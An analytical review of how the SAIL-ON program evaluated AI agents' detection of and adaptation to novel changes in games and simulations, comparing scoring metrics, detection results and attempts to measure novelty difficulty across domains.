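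This wouldn't help if the baseline never succeeds. Chadwick and colleagues planned to use NRP, ANRP and DNRP in the military domain, where a mission scores 1 if the jet destroys its target safely, 0.5 if it returns without destroying it, and 0 if it fails. Suppose the baseline is shot down every time because of the missiles' new range. An agent that always turns back scores 0.5 per mission, and an agent that always destroys the target scores 1. Both have an ANRP of 1.0, because the baseline contributes nothing to the sum, and both have a DNRP of 0.5. Only NRP would be higher for the agent that destroys the target.

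A ratio also requires a scale where zero means no performance and scores can't be negative. Win rates meet these conditions, but game scores may not. If a penalty like the egg in the Angry Birds competition pushed the baseline's score to −10,000 while the agent scored 5,000, the agent's PTI would be −1, even though it did better than the baseline.

### Is the agent good enough to use?

A relative score isn't enough to answer this, because it doesn't account for how much success the task requires. Suppose a jet faces longer-range missiles. If the baseline survives 5% of missions and the agent survives 14%, the agent's PTI is 0.74, the same as B's asymptotic score on novelty 15. But an air force that relied on this agent would lose 86 of every 100 aircraft. If the baseline survives 98% of missions and the agent 97%, the agent's PTI is just under 0.5, even though the agent may be fit for use.

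Measuring the size of the drop doesn't solve this either. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested language models that complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, before and after changes to the computer's setup. On one set of tasks, Kimi-2.6's success rate fell from 73.8% to 61.4%, and Mistral-Large-3's fell from 21.1% to 6.9%. The drops are similar, about 12 and 14 percentage points, but Kimi-2.6 still completes most of its tasks while Mistral-Large-3 fails at nearly all of them. Singh and colleagues therefore interpret the drop alongside the success rates.

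*NovPhy*, from the Angry Birds group, scores adaptation by the share of levels an agent passes, both over the whole novel phase and over its last part, and gives human results for comparison. It pairs each ordinary level with a novel one in which the ordinary solution no longer works. A high pass rate is therefore better evidence of adaptation than it would be in a test where some changes hardly matter. This design would suit PTI badly by driving an ordinary baseline toward zero.

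Someone still has to decide what pass rate is acceptable for each task. A 60% pass rate might be fine for a program that plays Angry Birds, but it would be unacceptable for one that flies aircraft.

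## How did the agents score, and did detecting the change help them?

SAIL-ON agents often performed well after changes they had missed, and sometimes performed badly even when they had correctly reported a change. Holder and colleagues reached the same conclusion from the program's three major evaluations, but they don't report program-wide scores to support it. The detailed figures come from papers about individual agents. An evaluation team ran the tests in some of these papers, and the agent's builders ran them in others.

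### Monopoly in 2021

The Monopoly agent from Arizona State and Tufts is the clearest early example. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues built the agent and published the results, but DARPA separately funded an evaluator to run the tests. The agent played against three programmed opponents, so a player no better than them would win about 25% of the games.

The evaluators used the program's early categories of class, attribute and representation. In these tests, a "representation" novelty moved properties around the board or into other color groups. The table compares the agent with the best result from any competing SAIL-ON team.

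| Novelty | Changes detected | Best competitor | Games won | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the change) | – | – | 76% | 64% |
| Class, easy | 40% | 20% | 71% | 58% |
| Class, medium | 47% | 20% | 65% | 62% |
| Class, hard | 48% | 24% | 29% | 43% |
| Attribute, easy | 90% | 80% | 70% | 62% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 20% | 62% | 46% |
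| Representation, easy | 52% | 3% | 75% | 58% |
| Representation, medium | 32% | 13% | 78% | 51% |
| Representation, hard | 32% | 20% | 82% | 68% |

On the hard representation novelties, the agent correctly detected only 32% of the changes but won about 82% of its games, more than it had won under the ordinary rules. On the hard class novelties, it detected 48% and won about 29%, barely more than an even share. A competitor that detected at most 24% of those changes won 43% of its games.

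The agent's design may explain these results. The simulator directly supplied some of the quantities the agent used to judge positions. If a property moved to another group, the agent could read the new layout and keep playing, whether or not it reported a change. A class novelty, such as a new kind of property or action, would be harder to handle because the agent's formula had no term for it. The agent may also have won often on representation novelties because the changes made its opponents, which followed fixed rules, play worse. The builders couldn't check either explanation because they had no access to the hidden novelties.

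Across all nine rows, the correlation between detection and winning is about 0.17, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. On average, the agent detected 56% of changes and the best competitor 32%, yet the agent's lead in games won was about 13 percentage points before the change and 12 after it. It won more often than its rivals mainly because it was already better at ordinary Monopoly.

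These figures are less precise than they look. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues don't say how many trials they ran for each row, but percentages such as 3.33% and 90.32% suggest about 30. With that many trials, a detection rate near 50% has a standard error of about nine points, so the difference between 40% and 48% on class novelties could easily be due to chance. The best competitor's win rate is also listed as 58.448% for both the easy class and easy representation novelties, which may be a copying error.

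### What later Monopoly tests added

This early result was published about halfway through the program. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* reports a later evaluation of an agent from the same two universities. The University of Southern California team that built the simulator ran at least 600 tournaments of 100 games, with changes to actions, interactions and relations.

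The agent detected every change in eight of the nine combinations of type and difficulty, and 80% in the ninth, the hard relation novelties. It raised no false alarms. Its builders had improved it since 2021, when it looked only one move ahead, so that it now simulated several moves under its latest version of the rules. But the types of novelty had changed too, so the two sets of detection rates aren't directly comparable.

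According to *Methods and Mechanisms*, the agent missed some relation novelties because they appear only when a player takes a particular action. One example is a new rule about building on a complete green color group, which is expensive to collect. An agent that never owns the group won't encounter the rule, but the rule also does it little harm.

The agent missed a fifth of the changes in the hard relation novelties, but its score there still works out to a win rate of about 94%, the third highest of the nine. Its lowest win rate, about 74%, came on the hard interaction novelties, where it detected every change.

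The drop of about five points in the agent's win rate on the hard interaction novelties is much too small to show that those changes hurt the agent. Before the change, the agent was playing ordinary Monopoly in all nine combinations, so its win rate should have been roughly the same in each, but it ranged from about 79% to 98%. The change sometimes came as early as the fifth game, which would leave few ordinary games to average.

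The builders' own comparison, with the agent's novelty handling switched on and off, gives better evidence that responding to changes helps:

| Type of novelty | Games won with novelty handling | Games won without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 83% | 76% | 7 points |
| Relation | 82% | 68% | 13 points |
| Interaction | 90% | 73% | 17 points |

The switch removed detection, characterization and adaptation together. The experiment is therefore evidence that the three steps combined helped the agents, but it can't show how much of the gain came from detection.

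### Minecraft: the best detector had the lowest task scores

A test in Polycraft, the Minecraft-based domain, comes closer to separating the two. *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, by Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, describes a Tufts agent that had to gather materials and craft a pogo stick while a rival competed for the same materials. A separate evaluation team ran several versions of the agent through 864 tournaments, three for each of 288 novelties.

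The basic version relied on logical rules and planning. The builders could add a behavior model, which had learned how the other characters normally act and flagged unusual behavior. They could also add a trial-and-error learner, which took over when all the agent's other ways of recovering from a failed action had failed.

| Version | Changes detected | False-alarm trials | Pogo sticks crafted |
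|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 83.3% | 3.2% | 64.4% |
| With behavior model | 86.1% | 6.1% | 64.0% |
| With learner | 84.7% | 2.3% | 66.6% |
| With both | 88.7% | 1.6% | 61.9% |

The version with both additions detected the most changes, raised the fewest false alarms and reported changes soonest, but it crafted the fewest pogo sticks. Goel and colleagues blame an unforeseen interaction between the two parts. The learner's experiments altered the surroundings, which could lead other characters to behave differently. The behavior model could then classify their behavior as a novelty, and the agent would stop to investigate a change it had caused itself.

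The results for "goals" novelties, in which another character pursues a new aim, better isolate the effect of detection. Adding the behavior model to the basic agent raised detection of these changes from 70% to 96%, but the share of pogo sticks crafted rose only from 81% to 83%. For "actions" novelties, detection rose from 61% to 74% and crafting stayed at about 94%. Crafting had little room to improve with the actions novelties, but with the goals novelties the agent still failed in almost a fifth of its games, and detecting more changes barely reduced those failures.

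Across the ten categories of novelty, the basic agent tended to succeed less often in those where it detected more of the changes, with a correlation of about −0.54. It detected 92% of changes to the environment and crafted a pogo stick 41% of the time. A change that blocks the usual way of making a pogo stick is easy to notice, because something stops working, and hard to get around for the same reason. This is a likelier explanation than detection making the agent worse.

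These results are limited as an independent test because the averages combine novelties the evaluators had shared with the agent's builders and novelties they had concealed. Each version also went through the tournaments only once. Two of the paper's authors had helped to build Polycraft, although the evaluation team kept the concealed novelties from the people who designed the agent.

The evaluators also ran three 50-game tournaments in which nothing changed. The version with the behavior model raised false alarms in 3 of the 150 games, spread across two tournaments. With a 2% risk per game, about two in three tournaments of that length would have at least one false alarm.

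### People against programs in Angry Birds

*NovPhy* compares programs with people. Its designers applied eight novelties to five kinds of physical problem, such as rolling an object into a pig or dropping one on it, for a total of 40 combinations. They tested 47 volunteers aged 20 to 35, none experienced at the game, who played ten trials each. They also tested 11 programs on 40 trials of every combination.

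The designers told seven of the programs when the change arrived, and the other four had to detect it themselves. The seven could learn or search for new solutions, or were earlier versions of programs that could. The table compares people with Relational Adapt, one of the two best programs at coping with change, and with Data Lab, the best at detecting it. Pass rates cover the last two of the four novel levels that people played and the last 20 of the 40 that the programs played.

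| Change | People detected | People passed | Relational Adapt passed | Data Lab detected | Data Lab passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pig or block has a new color | 100% | 95% | 80% | 65% | 37% |
| A fan blows objects sideways | 95% | 85% | 67% | 49% | 5% |
| An upward air current gets stronger | 90% | 78% | 63% | 44% | 3% |
| Round wooden objects become magnetic | 95% | 69% | 72% | 42% | 10% |
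| The slingshot moves to the right side | 100% | 97% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| Gravity pulls upward | 96% | 92% | 0% | 44% | 0% |
| The air current pushes downward | 92% | 78% | 54% | 43% | 8% |
| A storm follows the first bird | 97% | 76% | 20% | 46% | 13% |

On average, people passed 84% of these later levels and Relational Adapt passed about 44%. The program did slightly better than people only with the magnetic objects, and it had ten times as many novel levels to learn from. After the same number of levels as people, it was still behind. The comparison dates from 2023, and none of the programs was a large language model, so it is weak evidence of how today's best systems would do.

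When the slingshot moved or gravity reversed, the learning programs passed essentially no levels, even though they detected the change. They aimed with a trajectory planner that the designers supplied, which was built for ordinary physics. None of the programs could correct the planner, which they needed to do to recover.

Knowing about a change also did little for programs that learned slowly. One used a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns by trial and error which shots work. When it just kept training after the change, it passed about 19% of later levels. With an added component for adapting to novelty, it passed about 44%. Both versions received the same notice, so the difference came from how well they could use it.

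Detecting a change and coping with it were more closely linked in people. In a few combinations, players who took longer to notice a change tended to pass fewer levels. *NovPhy* identifies only one combination in which performance was independent of detection, a stronger air current in a problem that needs a single direct hit. The change there was subtle, and players could correct for it by adjusting their aim slightly.

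There were too few missed changes to say much about the other combinations, though. The volunteers detected the change correctly in 96% of about 470 trials, which leaves about 19 failures spread over 40 combinations. Many combinations must therefore have had no failures to compare with the successes.

### When does an agent need to detect a change?

Holder and colleagues conclude that reaction performance "does not directly depend on accurate novelty detection". The Monopoly and Polycraft results support this, but detection can still affect performance indirectly. Many agents start adapting only after an internal alarm. If such an agent misses a harmful change that it could have handled, it performs worse than it would have if it had detected the change.

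*A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) reports tests that HYDRA's builders ran themselves. One used a version of CartPole in which the cart moves in two directions. HYDRA predicts how the cart and pole should move, and it starts to repair its model if the difference between its prediction and what it observes passes a threshold.

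In one experiment, every push became twice as strong after the seventh episode. The scores of HYDRA and a version that couldn't repair its model both immediately fell by 80% to 90%. HYDRA returned to a perfect score within a couple of episodes, but the other version never recovered. HYDRA's recovery depended on detecting the change, because detection triggers the repair.

Detecting a change is much less useful if the change does no harm, if the agent reads the new values anyway, or if the agent has no way to counter it. Agents may have simply read the new values in Monopoly's hard representation novelties, and they clearly had no way to counter the reversed slingshot.

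Detection also has a drawback, because an agent that explores to find out whether the world has changed uses time and moves it needed for its task. Holder and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between exploring for novelty and exploiting what the agent has found. The Polycraft agent that investigated its own side effects explored too much.

### Does it help to know what has changed?

After detecting a change, an agent can try to characterize it, which means working out what changed. *Methods and Mechanisms* explains this with the fine for leaving jail in Monopoly, which is normally $50. When a player with $500 pays the fine, the agent expects the player to have $450 left but sees $477. The agent then tries every possible fine from $1 to $500, discards those that would leave the wrong amount, and finds that only $23 fits. It can then use the new fine in its plans.

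Holder and colleagues report that agent teams developed ways to characterize novelties, but that this "did not significantly enhance" their agents' ability to adapt. The finding carries some weight because one of the paper's four authors, Bryan Loyall, led the team behind Coltrane, an agent built around characterization. Coltrane was meant to work out the nature of a change rapidly from a limited number of observations (Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025, *Coltrane*).

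Mohan and colleagues' results seem at first to contradict the finding. When they made the cart ten times heavier, HYDRA's score fell to about 40% of the full score, then recovered to about 100% in as few as six episodes. The score of a deep Q-network that kept learning fell to about 20% and took 300 episodes to reach about 40%.

HYDRA recovered quickly because it worked out what had changed. It tried small alterations to the numbers in its model, replayed its recent actions under each one, and looked for the alteration that best reproduced what it had observed. In one run, it added 9 to the cart's original mass of 1, which exactly matched the real change. These alterations also gave its builders a readable record of what it had learned.

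However, HYDRA's builders tested it on changes that they expected it to detect and handle, and the cart's mass was already on the list of numbers it could alter. DARPA had criticized this kind of self-made test. The result shows that the repair method works when the right number is on the list.

The two results also concern somewhat different things. SAIL-ON asked agents to describe the change in the agreed language. HYDRA needs a usable estimate of the cart's mass, but it doesn't need to label the change an "attribute" novelty, as evaluators would. When the force of each push doubled from 10 to 20 newtons, HYDRA sometimes estimated 21 and still recovered, so its estimates don't have to be exact.

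Some agents recovered without a correct explanation of the change. In one Polycraft novelty, a new species of birch tree yielded no rubber, though oak trees still did. The basic agent sometimes chose a birch, failed and gave up. The version with the learner didn't work out that birches have no rubber, but it found that it could break every birch in sight, which left its planner with only oaks to choose from.

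HYDRA did something similar in Angry Birds. In one level, hitting the lower of two pigs brought down a tower that blocked every shot at the other. HYDRA normally shot at the lower pig first. After failing, it moved its first target to the end of the list, without working out that the tower had caused the failure. Its builders found that HYDRA's success rate rose to about 50%, while a version that kept the original order never succeeded.

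Scheirer gives a different reason for characterizing changes. He agrees that detection is "not inherently useful by itself", but argues that an agent must characterize a change to decide whether to respond to it or ignore it. Otherwise, it may waste effort on nuisance novelties, which make no difference to its task. The Polycraft agent that responded to its own side effects supports his argument, because it made plenty of detections but couldn't tell which ones deserved attention.

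### How much of the success was resilience?

Holder and colleagues attribute some good scores to resilience, which they count as a legitimate part of coping with an open world, alongside adaptation.

HYDRA's builders tested it in CartPole with stronger gravity. Raising gravity from 9.8 to 20 meters per second squared made little difference to the score, and HYDRA attempted no repairs. At 40, it did slightly worse and tried a repair in 30% of trials. At 80, the cart became impossible to control, and HYDRA kept searching for a repair that didn't exist. An evaluator looking only at the scores might have credited HYDRA with adapting to doubled gravity, when its original plans had continued to work.

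An agent can also be resilient by luck. In one Polycraft novelty, the rival character began to collect diamonds first, which threatened to leave none for the agent. The basic agent didn't notice but still did fairly well, because its planner happened to mine diamonds early too. With the behavior model, the agent detected the rival's new habit and deliberately copied it. The final scores alone wouldn't show which agent had understood the threat.

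An agent's measured resilience depends heavily on which changes the test includes. The Monopoly agent still won most of its games with its novelty handling switched off, so many of those changes can't have hurt it much. *Methods and Mechanisms* acknowledges that some were nuisance novelties. In *NovPhy*, where the ordinary solution fails after the change, a deep Q-network that did no further learning passed only about 15% of the later novel levels on average. It passed 65% when the change was a new color, but no more than 10% for most other changes.

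Whether a good score comes from resilience or adaptation matters a great deal for predicting how an agent will perform when conditions change further, though it may not matter to someone choosing an agent to use. For example, HYDRA's success at a gravity of 20 did not indicate that it would fail at 80.

### Why want detection anyway?

A person responsible for an agent may need to know about a change even if the agent copes with it. On the hard representation novelties in 2021, the Monopoly agent failed to give a correct report in 68% of trials while winning about 82% of its games. An operator who watched only the results would have thought that nothing had changed, and would have had no reason to watch more closely for the next change, which could have been one of the hard class novelties.

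When an agent can't adapt, detecting the change may be the most useful thing it can do. The learning programs in *NovPhy* passed none of the levels with the slingshot on the right, while people passed 97% of the later ones. A program that recognized the problem and handed control to a person would have done far better than any program that kept trying. With gravity at 80, nobody could have controlled the cart, but an operator who was warned could have switched off the machine.

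These benefits depend on alarms that people can trust. Goel and colleagues also tested a version of their Polycraft agent that looked for novelty only in images. It detected 57% of changes and raised a false alarm in 34% of tournaments. An operator who had to investigate every alarm would probably soon ignore them. The versions that used logical descriptions of the world raised false alarms in only 2% to 6% of tournaments.

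None of the task scores in these evaluations gives an agent credit for a useful warning. A Monopoly agent that reports a change but loses gets the same win rate as one that loses without noticing anything. Goel and colleagues ask whether detection should remain a by-product of the main task or earn agents a separate reward. Their agent always prioritized the pogo stick, so it missed some novelties because it never went looking for them. With a separate reward, an agent could weigh the value of finding a change against the time it would take.

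### The military simulation

The program's military test gave partial credit for caution. In the jet scenario that Chadwick and colleagues describe, the evaluators called each mission a "battle" and a series of missions a "campaign". Even ordinary battles varied, for example in where the aircraft and launchers started, so an agent couldn't treat every difference as a novelty.

An agent scored 0.5, halfway between failure and success, if it turned back without losing an aircraft and stayed within the time limit. This makes sense for a military task because, if the missiles reach farther than the agent expected, turning back saves the aircraft and lets commanders make a new plan. In Monopoly, an agent has no comparable way to limit its losses and ask for help.

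Chadwick and colleagues also wanted to use this score to measure detection, but it can mislead in both directions. An agent can succeed without detecting the change. It might also correctly report that the missiles have a longer range, try a new route and still lose the aircraft. Its score of 0 would then be counted as a failure to detect the change, even though its report could have saved the next pilot.

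Chadwick and colleagues describe the test's design but give no agent scores. They were starting with fixed changes, such as a single new missile range, and planned to draw the changes at random later. Holder and colleagues refer readers to a 2024 paper by Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues for later work, on planning in a high-fidelity military simulation.

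## Can the difficulty of a novelty be compared across domains?

SAIL-ON needed a reliable way to compare difficulty across domains but didn't find one. Each agent faced novelties graded easy, medium or hard in several domains. Suppose an agent keeps 80% of its usual performance on hard Monopoly novelties and 20% on hard CartPole novelties. It may be better at adapting in Monopoly, or the Monopoly evaluators may have graded milder changes as hard. Nobody can tell which from the scores, and someone who sees only the 50% average wouldn't know there was a difference to explain.

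*Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* explains that researchers in the program wanted to compare whole domains and to predict how hard a new change would be to detect, characterize and adapt to.

### What the labels meant

The papers about the difficulty labels don't give a rule for assigning them. Kejriwal and Thomas write that their Monopoly library covered a range of "expected degrees of difficulty", which suggests that the designers judged the difficulty themselves before any agent had played.

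The papers also differ on what the difficulty labels describe. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* applies them to both detection and adaptation. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) repeats the passage almost word for word but mentions only adaptation, without explaining the change. A change that is hard to notice but easy to handle could therefore count as hard under the earlier definition, but would be easy under the later one.

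The 2021 Monopoly results don't fit either definition well, since Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' agent won more games on representation novelties labeled hard than on those labeled easy. The designers could only predict difficulty when they assigned the labels, because they couldn't know which assumptions an agent relied on.

### Visibility, harm and adaptation

A single difficulty label can mix up three properties of a change: how visible it is, how much it harms an agent that ignores it, and how hard it is to adapt to.

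Suppose every color group on the Monopoly board gets a new color, but each property stays in its group. The change is immediately visible and harmless, so there is nothing to adapt to.

Now suppose one of the two dice lands on six half the time. An agent would need many rolls to detect this. The average total rises from 7 to 8, and a total of 12 becomes three times as likely (1/12 instead of 1/36), while a total of 7 is as likely as before. The change probably does little harm, because all four players use the same dice. An agent that calculates the odds of each roll can adapt easily, since it only has to replace six probabilities.

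The loaded die is therefore hard to detect but easy to adapt to. In Angry Birds, a program with a fixed aiming method can easily detect that the slingshot has moved but cannot overcome the change.

Bercasio and colleagues use similar distinctions to filter the candidate novelties their software generates. A novelty is "relevant" if it affects the agent's performance, "noticeable" if it changes what the agent observes, and "controllable" if it changes which strategies work well. If extreme gravity makes a pole fall whatever the agent does, the change is relevant and noticeable but not controllable, because no adaptation will help. At the time, they could automate only the filter for relevance.

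### Predicting difficulty in Angry Birds

The Angry Birds group at the Australian National University tried to calculate difficulty in advance, treating detection and adaptation separately.

In *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (2021), Pinto, Xue and colleagues studied objects that look ordinary but behave differently, such as a block with less friction. A player can notice lower friction only if the block slides. For each level, a program worked out which objects a bird could reach, what each hit would set in motion, and whether that motion would reveal the change. It rated a level harder if fewer of the possible shots would reveal the change, or if even a well-chosen series of shots would take longer to reveal it.

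Twenty volunteers then played levels with one of three changes: pigs that fell more slowly, bouncier wood or tougher stone. They detected each change most often in the levels rated easy and least often in those rated hard. With the slow-falling pigs, every player detected the change in the easy levels and nobody did in the hard ones.

The same change can therefore be obvious in one level and practically invisible in another, so detection depends heavily on the level as well as the change. The researchers generated 100 levels for each change and rated a third of them easy, a third medium and a third hard. These ratings can't be compared between changes, because "hard" meant only that a level was harder than most others with the same change.

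In *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction*, Nikonova, Xue and colleagues (2022) tried to predict how hard a change is to adapt to. They had 50 programs play at random before and after each of 12 changes, and compared the solutions, meaning the sequences of shots that cleared a level. Their difficulty score rises if fewer solutions remain or if the new solutions differ more from the old ones. They called a change easy if it scored zero or less, medium if it scored up to 0.3, and hard if it scored above that.

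Agents built to handle novelty then played more than 1,000 levels with each change. They passed about 39% of levels with the easy changes, 39% with the medium ones and 22% with the hard ones. The method identified a harder group of changes, but the agents did about equally well on those it rated easy and medium.

Across the 12 changes, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.70 between the difficulty score and the change in the agents' pass rate. The strength of this correlation depends mostly on two extreme cases, one where the pass rate fell by 35% and one where it rose by 20%. Without them, the correlation is about −0.26.

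Nikonova and colleagues expect the method to carry over easily to other domains, but it works only if random players sometimes succeed, and in Polycraft they almost never would. Doctor and colleagues consider a much simpler task than crafting a pogo stick: walking 12 steps to a tree and breaking off some wood. With 43 possible actions at each step and no actions to spare, a random player would succeed about once in two billion billion attempts.

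### Complexity and difficulty

*Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* starts with the domain instead of the change. It distinguishes complexity, which describes the whole space of possibilities in a domain, from difficulty, which is the challenge a particular novelty poses within that space.

A city street is far more complex than a chessboard because it contains thousands of kinds of objects, but driving forward one yard is much easier than beating a strong opponent at chess. A novelty can also raise complexity while lowering difficulty. For example, adding a boulder to a maze introduces one more kind of object, but the boulder may block a wrong turn and make the exit easier to find.

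The paper then divides complexity into an intrinsic part, which exists whether or not an agent is present, and an extrinsic part, which depends on the agent and its skills:

| Part | Component | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Environment space | The objects, other agents, relationships and rules in the domain |
| Intrinsic | Task solution space | The possible routes to completing the task |
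| Extrinsic | Performance space | The range of scores and how the agent earns them |
| Extrinsic | Goal space | The goals available, such as winning or winning with the most money |
| Extrinsic | Planning space | The plans that an agent could generate |
| Extrinsic | Skills space | The physical and mental abilities that the task requires |

A rock in the road can stop a robot vacuum cleaner but not a bulldozer, which illustrates why the framework has an extrinsic part.

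The researchers also considered moving agents out of simulations. Their main example is the planning software for an underwater robot. In the simulator, a new sensor reading meant that something had changed. In the sea, noise produced many different readings for effectively the same situation, so an agent built for the simulator could keep reporting discrepancies and making new plans while the robot drifted off course. The developers had to group similar readings together before the software could work in open water.

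### Putting numbers on complexity

In their later paper, Doctor and colleagues turn the framework into three kinds of measurement:

- Dimensionality is the size of the space of possibilities.
- Sparsity describes how rare successful courses of action are, or how thinly the useful information is spread.
- Diversity describes how varied the information is and how hard it is to summarize.

They estimate these for several domains, including four connected with SAIL-ON. The table gives two measures of dimensionality as powers of ten, so 6 means a million. The last Monopoly figure follows from their estimates of 12 possible outcomes per turn and 120 turns per game.

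| Domain | Possible states | Possible courses of a game |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 6 | 30 |
| CartPole in three dimensions | 24 | 60 |
| Monopoly | about 80 | about 130 |
| Polycraft pogo-stick task | 60 | 817 |

Monopoly is more complex than the Polycraft task by the number of states, but much less complex by the number of ways a game can go. Anyone adjusting agents' scores for domain complexity would have to choose between these measures, and the framework provides no method for choosing.

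Some of the numbers also depend on arbitrary choices. A cart can be anywhere along its track, so Doctor and colleagues make the states countable by dividing the track into 100 positions, a precision they acknowledge is somewhat arbitrary. Dividing each of the four quantities that describe a CartPole state ten times more finely would raise the score from 6 to 10 without changing the game.

Sparsity and diversity are even harder to compare, because their calculation differs between domains. For CartPole, sparsity is the share of action sequences that succeed, so a lower number means that success is rarer. For images of handwritten digits, the reported sparsity of 0.813 reflects the blank background, and a higher number means that the information is sparser. The diversity scores use the same formula for entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread, but apply it to each player's chances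 of winning in Monopoly, the facts needed to describe the scene in Polycraft, and the brightness of pixels in images.

Doctor and colleagues didn't test their estimates against the scores of SAIL-ON agents. The closest they came was a version of CartPole in which gravity rises from 9.8 to 250 meters per second squared. In earlier experiments, this change had cut the average performance of a deep Q-network roughly in half. The share of successful action sequences fell only slightly, from 0.117 to 0.112, and the diversity score for the game's features fell from 20.6 to 17.6.

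This is consistent with the framework's definitions, because stronger gravity makes success harder but leaves the space of possibilities almost unchanged. But the program needed a way to tell how hard such changes were. Both papers leave open whether tasks in a more complex domain are always harder or only harder on average.

### Measuring difficulty with a reference agent

Evaluators can do without a theory of difficulty by running an agent with and without the novelty and measuring how much its results change. Bercasio and colleagues did this to check that the novelties from their software were worth using.

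For Monopoly, the researchers trained an agent by trial and error and had it play three identical programmed opponents. In 20 runs of 10,000 ordinary games each, it won an average of 6,943 games per run, with a standard deviation of about 46. They then ran three tournaments of 10,000 games with each novelty. They called the size of the effect "viability" and rated it low if the win rate moved by 0.66% to 4%, medium from 4% to 9%, and high above 9%.

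Of the 12 novelties in the paper's results, 11 had high viability. When players received $1,000 for passing Go, the agent's win rate fell by about 20%. When they lost $500 instead, it rose by about 5%, and this was the only novelty with medium viability. The largest fall was 99.9%. The paper labels these changes "absolute", but they must be relative, because a win rate of 69% can't fall by 99.9 percentage points.

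In VizDoom, the reference agent won 99.1% of ordinary games. Its win rate fell to between 0% and 52.6%, depending on which of six changes was made, so all six had high viability.

This method needs few resources, works in any domain with a suitable agent, and gives a result before the agents under test have played. But it has several weaknesses as a measure of difficulty.

Viability counts gains as well as losses, so a change can have high viability because it makes the game easier. The categories are also too coarse to rank the novelties by difficulty, since 17 of the 18 fall into the top one. Viability was still enough for Bercasio and colleagues, who only wanted to discard changes with no effect.

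Even the raw percentages mean different things in different domains. A Monopoly player facing three equally skilled opponents wins about 25% of games. The reference agent wins 69%, so its skill adds about 44 percentage points. A 20% fall in its win rate removes about 14 points, or nearly a third of that advantage. If an unskilled player never wins in VizDoom, the same 20% fall removes only a fifth of the agent's advantage there. The VizDoom agent also already wins 99.1% of its games, so a change that makes the game much easier can hardly raise its score.

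Most importantly, the method measures how much a change harms one agent that doesn't try to adapt. A change can ruin that agent's performance and still be easy to adapt to.

### The choice of reference agent

Suppose a Monopoly agent looks up every rent before it moves but assumes there are always two dice. A second agent counts the dice before every roll but has memorized the rents. Extra dice will seem hard and doubled rents easy if evaluators use the first agent as their reference, and the reverse if they use the second.

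The choice of reference agent also affects how well other agents appear to perform. If the rent-checking agent is the reference, many of the novelties rated hard will be changes to the dice. The rival will handle these well and appear to excel at hard novelties, when it only has different weaknesses from the reference agent. This is circular, because evaluators have to choose an agent to build the scale they wanted for comparing agents.

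The problem gets worse if the reference agent is also the scoring baseline, because choosing hard novelties by how badly that agent does tends to produce high PTI scores.

Difficulty still depends on the reference even when the reference is more complex. Doctor and colleagues describe a measure based on how large a neural network has to be to succeed. They trained networks of different depths to balance a pole under one level of gravity and tested them under another. The networks generally needed more layers when gravity increased than when it decreased. This is an improvement because it measures difficulty for a whole family of agents, but the result may not apply to a planning program with an explicit number for gravity, which belongs to a different family.

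Evaluators could rate a novelty's difficulty by how much it hurts the performance of a varied group of reference agents, and publish the results for each agent. Exam boards similarly judge a question by the share of candidates who get it wrong. The rating would then describe how hard the novelty is for those agents, and readers could see whether it was hard for all of them or only some.

### Is this a practical limit or one of principle?

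In their 2025 account of the program, Holder and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear way" to measure difficulty in advance, because nobody has found a clear set of variables that determines a task's difficulty and because difficulty depends heavily on the agent's abilities.

The missing variables are a practical problem that further research could reduce. Pinto, Xue and colleagues were able to predict in which levels human players would miss a change, and Nikonova and colleagues identified a group of changes that agents found harder. Holder and colleagues recommend looking for features that make adaptation harder.

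The difficulty of a novelty depends on the agent, so one number can't measure it for every agent. Extra dice are harder than doubled rents for one of the two Monopoly agents and easier for the other, so no single ranking of the two changes can be right for both, even with more data. *NovelGym* also treats novelty as relative to the agent, and recommends controlling for what each agent already knows when comparing agents.

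Alspector (2021), in *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty*, proposes a measure of difficulty that reflects this dependence. It divides the amount of editing that an agent's model of the world needs by the size of the edited model. If the new model takes 1,000 bits to describe and 100 of them weren't in the old one, the difficulty is roughly 0.1. This would explain why a heavier cart was a small problem for HYDRA, which had to change one number, and a large one for a deep Q-network, which had to adjust many connections.

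The proposal is hard to put into practice. The exact version requires the shortest possible description of each model, which no program can compute in general. Alspector suggests approximating it with file-compression methods, but these approximations were untested when the paper appeared. A small edit to a model can also be hard for an agent to find. For the loaded die, the model needs only a few new probabilities, but the agent has to watch many rolls to learn them.

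SAIL-ON's design created a further obstacle. Calculating how much an agent's model must change requires inspecting the model, and the firewall was there to stop the people writing the novelties from doing so. A separate group, such as the government team, could have made the calculation after the novelties were final. But the result would have measured difficulty separately for each agent, so "hard" would have referred to different changes for different agents.

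Evaluators can often rank different strengths of the same change by difficulty, such as gravity at 20, 40 and 80 in CartPole. They can also sometimes show that a change makes success impossible for everyone. But they can't use either comparison to determine whether doubled gravity in CartPole is harder than a third die in Monopoly.

### How the mix of novelties affects rankings

Without a common scale, an average score depends on which novelties the evaluators happened to include. Suppose a specialist agent succeeds after 90% of color changes and 30% of dice changes, while an all-rounder succeeds after 60% and 50%. Their average scores depend on the test:

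| Novelties in the test | Specialist | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|
| 8 color changes, 2 dice changes | 78% | 58% |
| 5 color changes, 5 dice changes | 60% | 55% |
| 2 color changes, 8 dice changes | 42% | 52% |

The specialist wins if color changes make up more than 40% of the test, and the all-rounder wins if they make up less, even though the agents are the same in both cases. An evaluation team could decide the winner without meaning to if it included more color changes because it found them easier to program.

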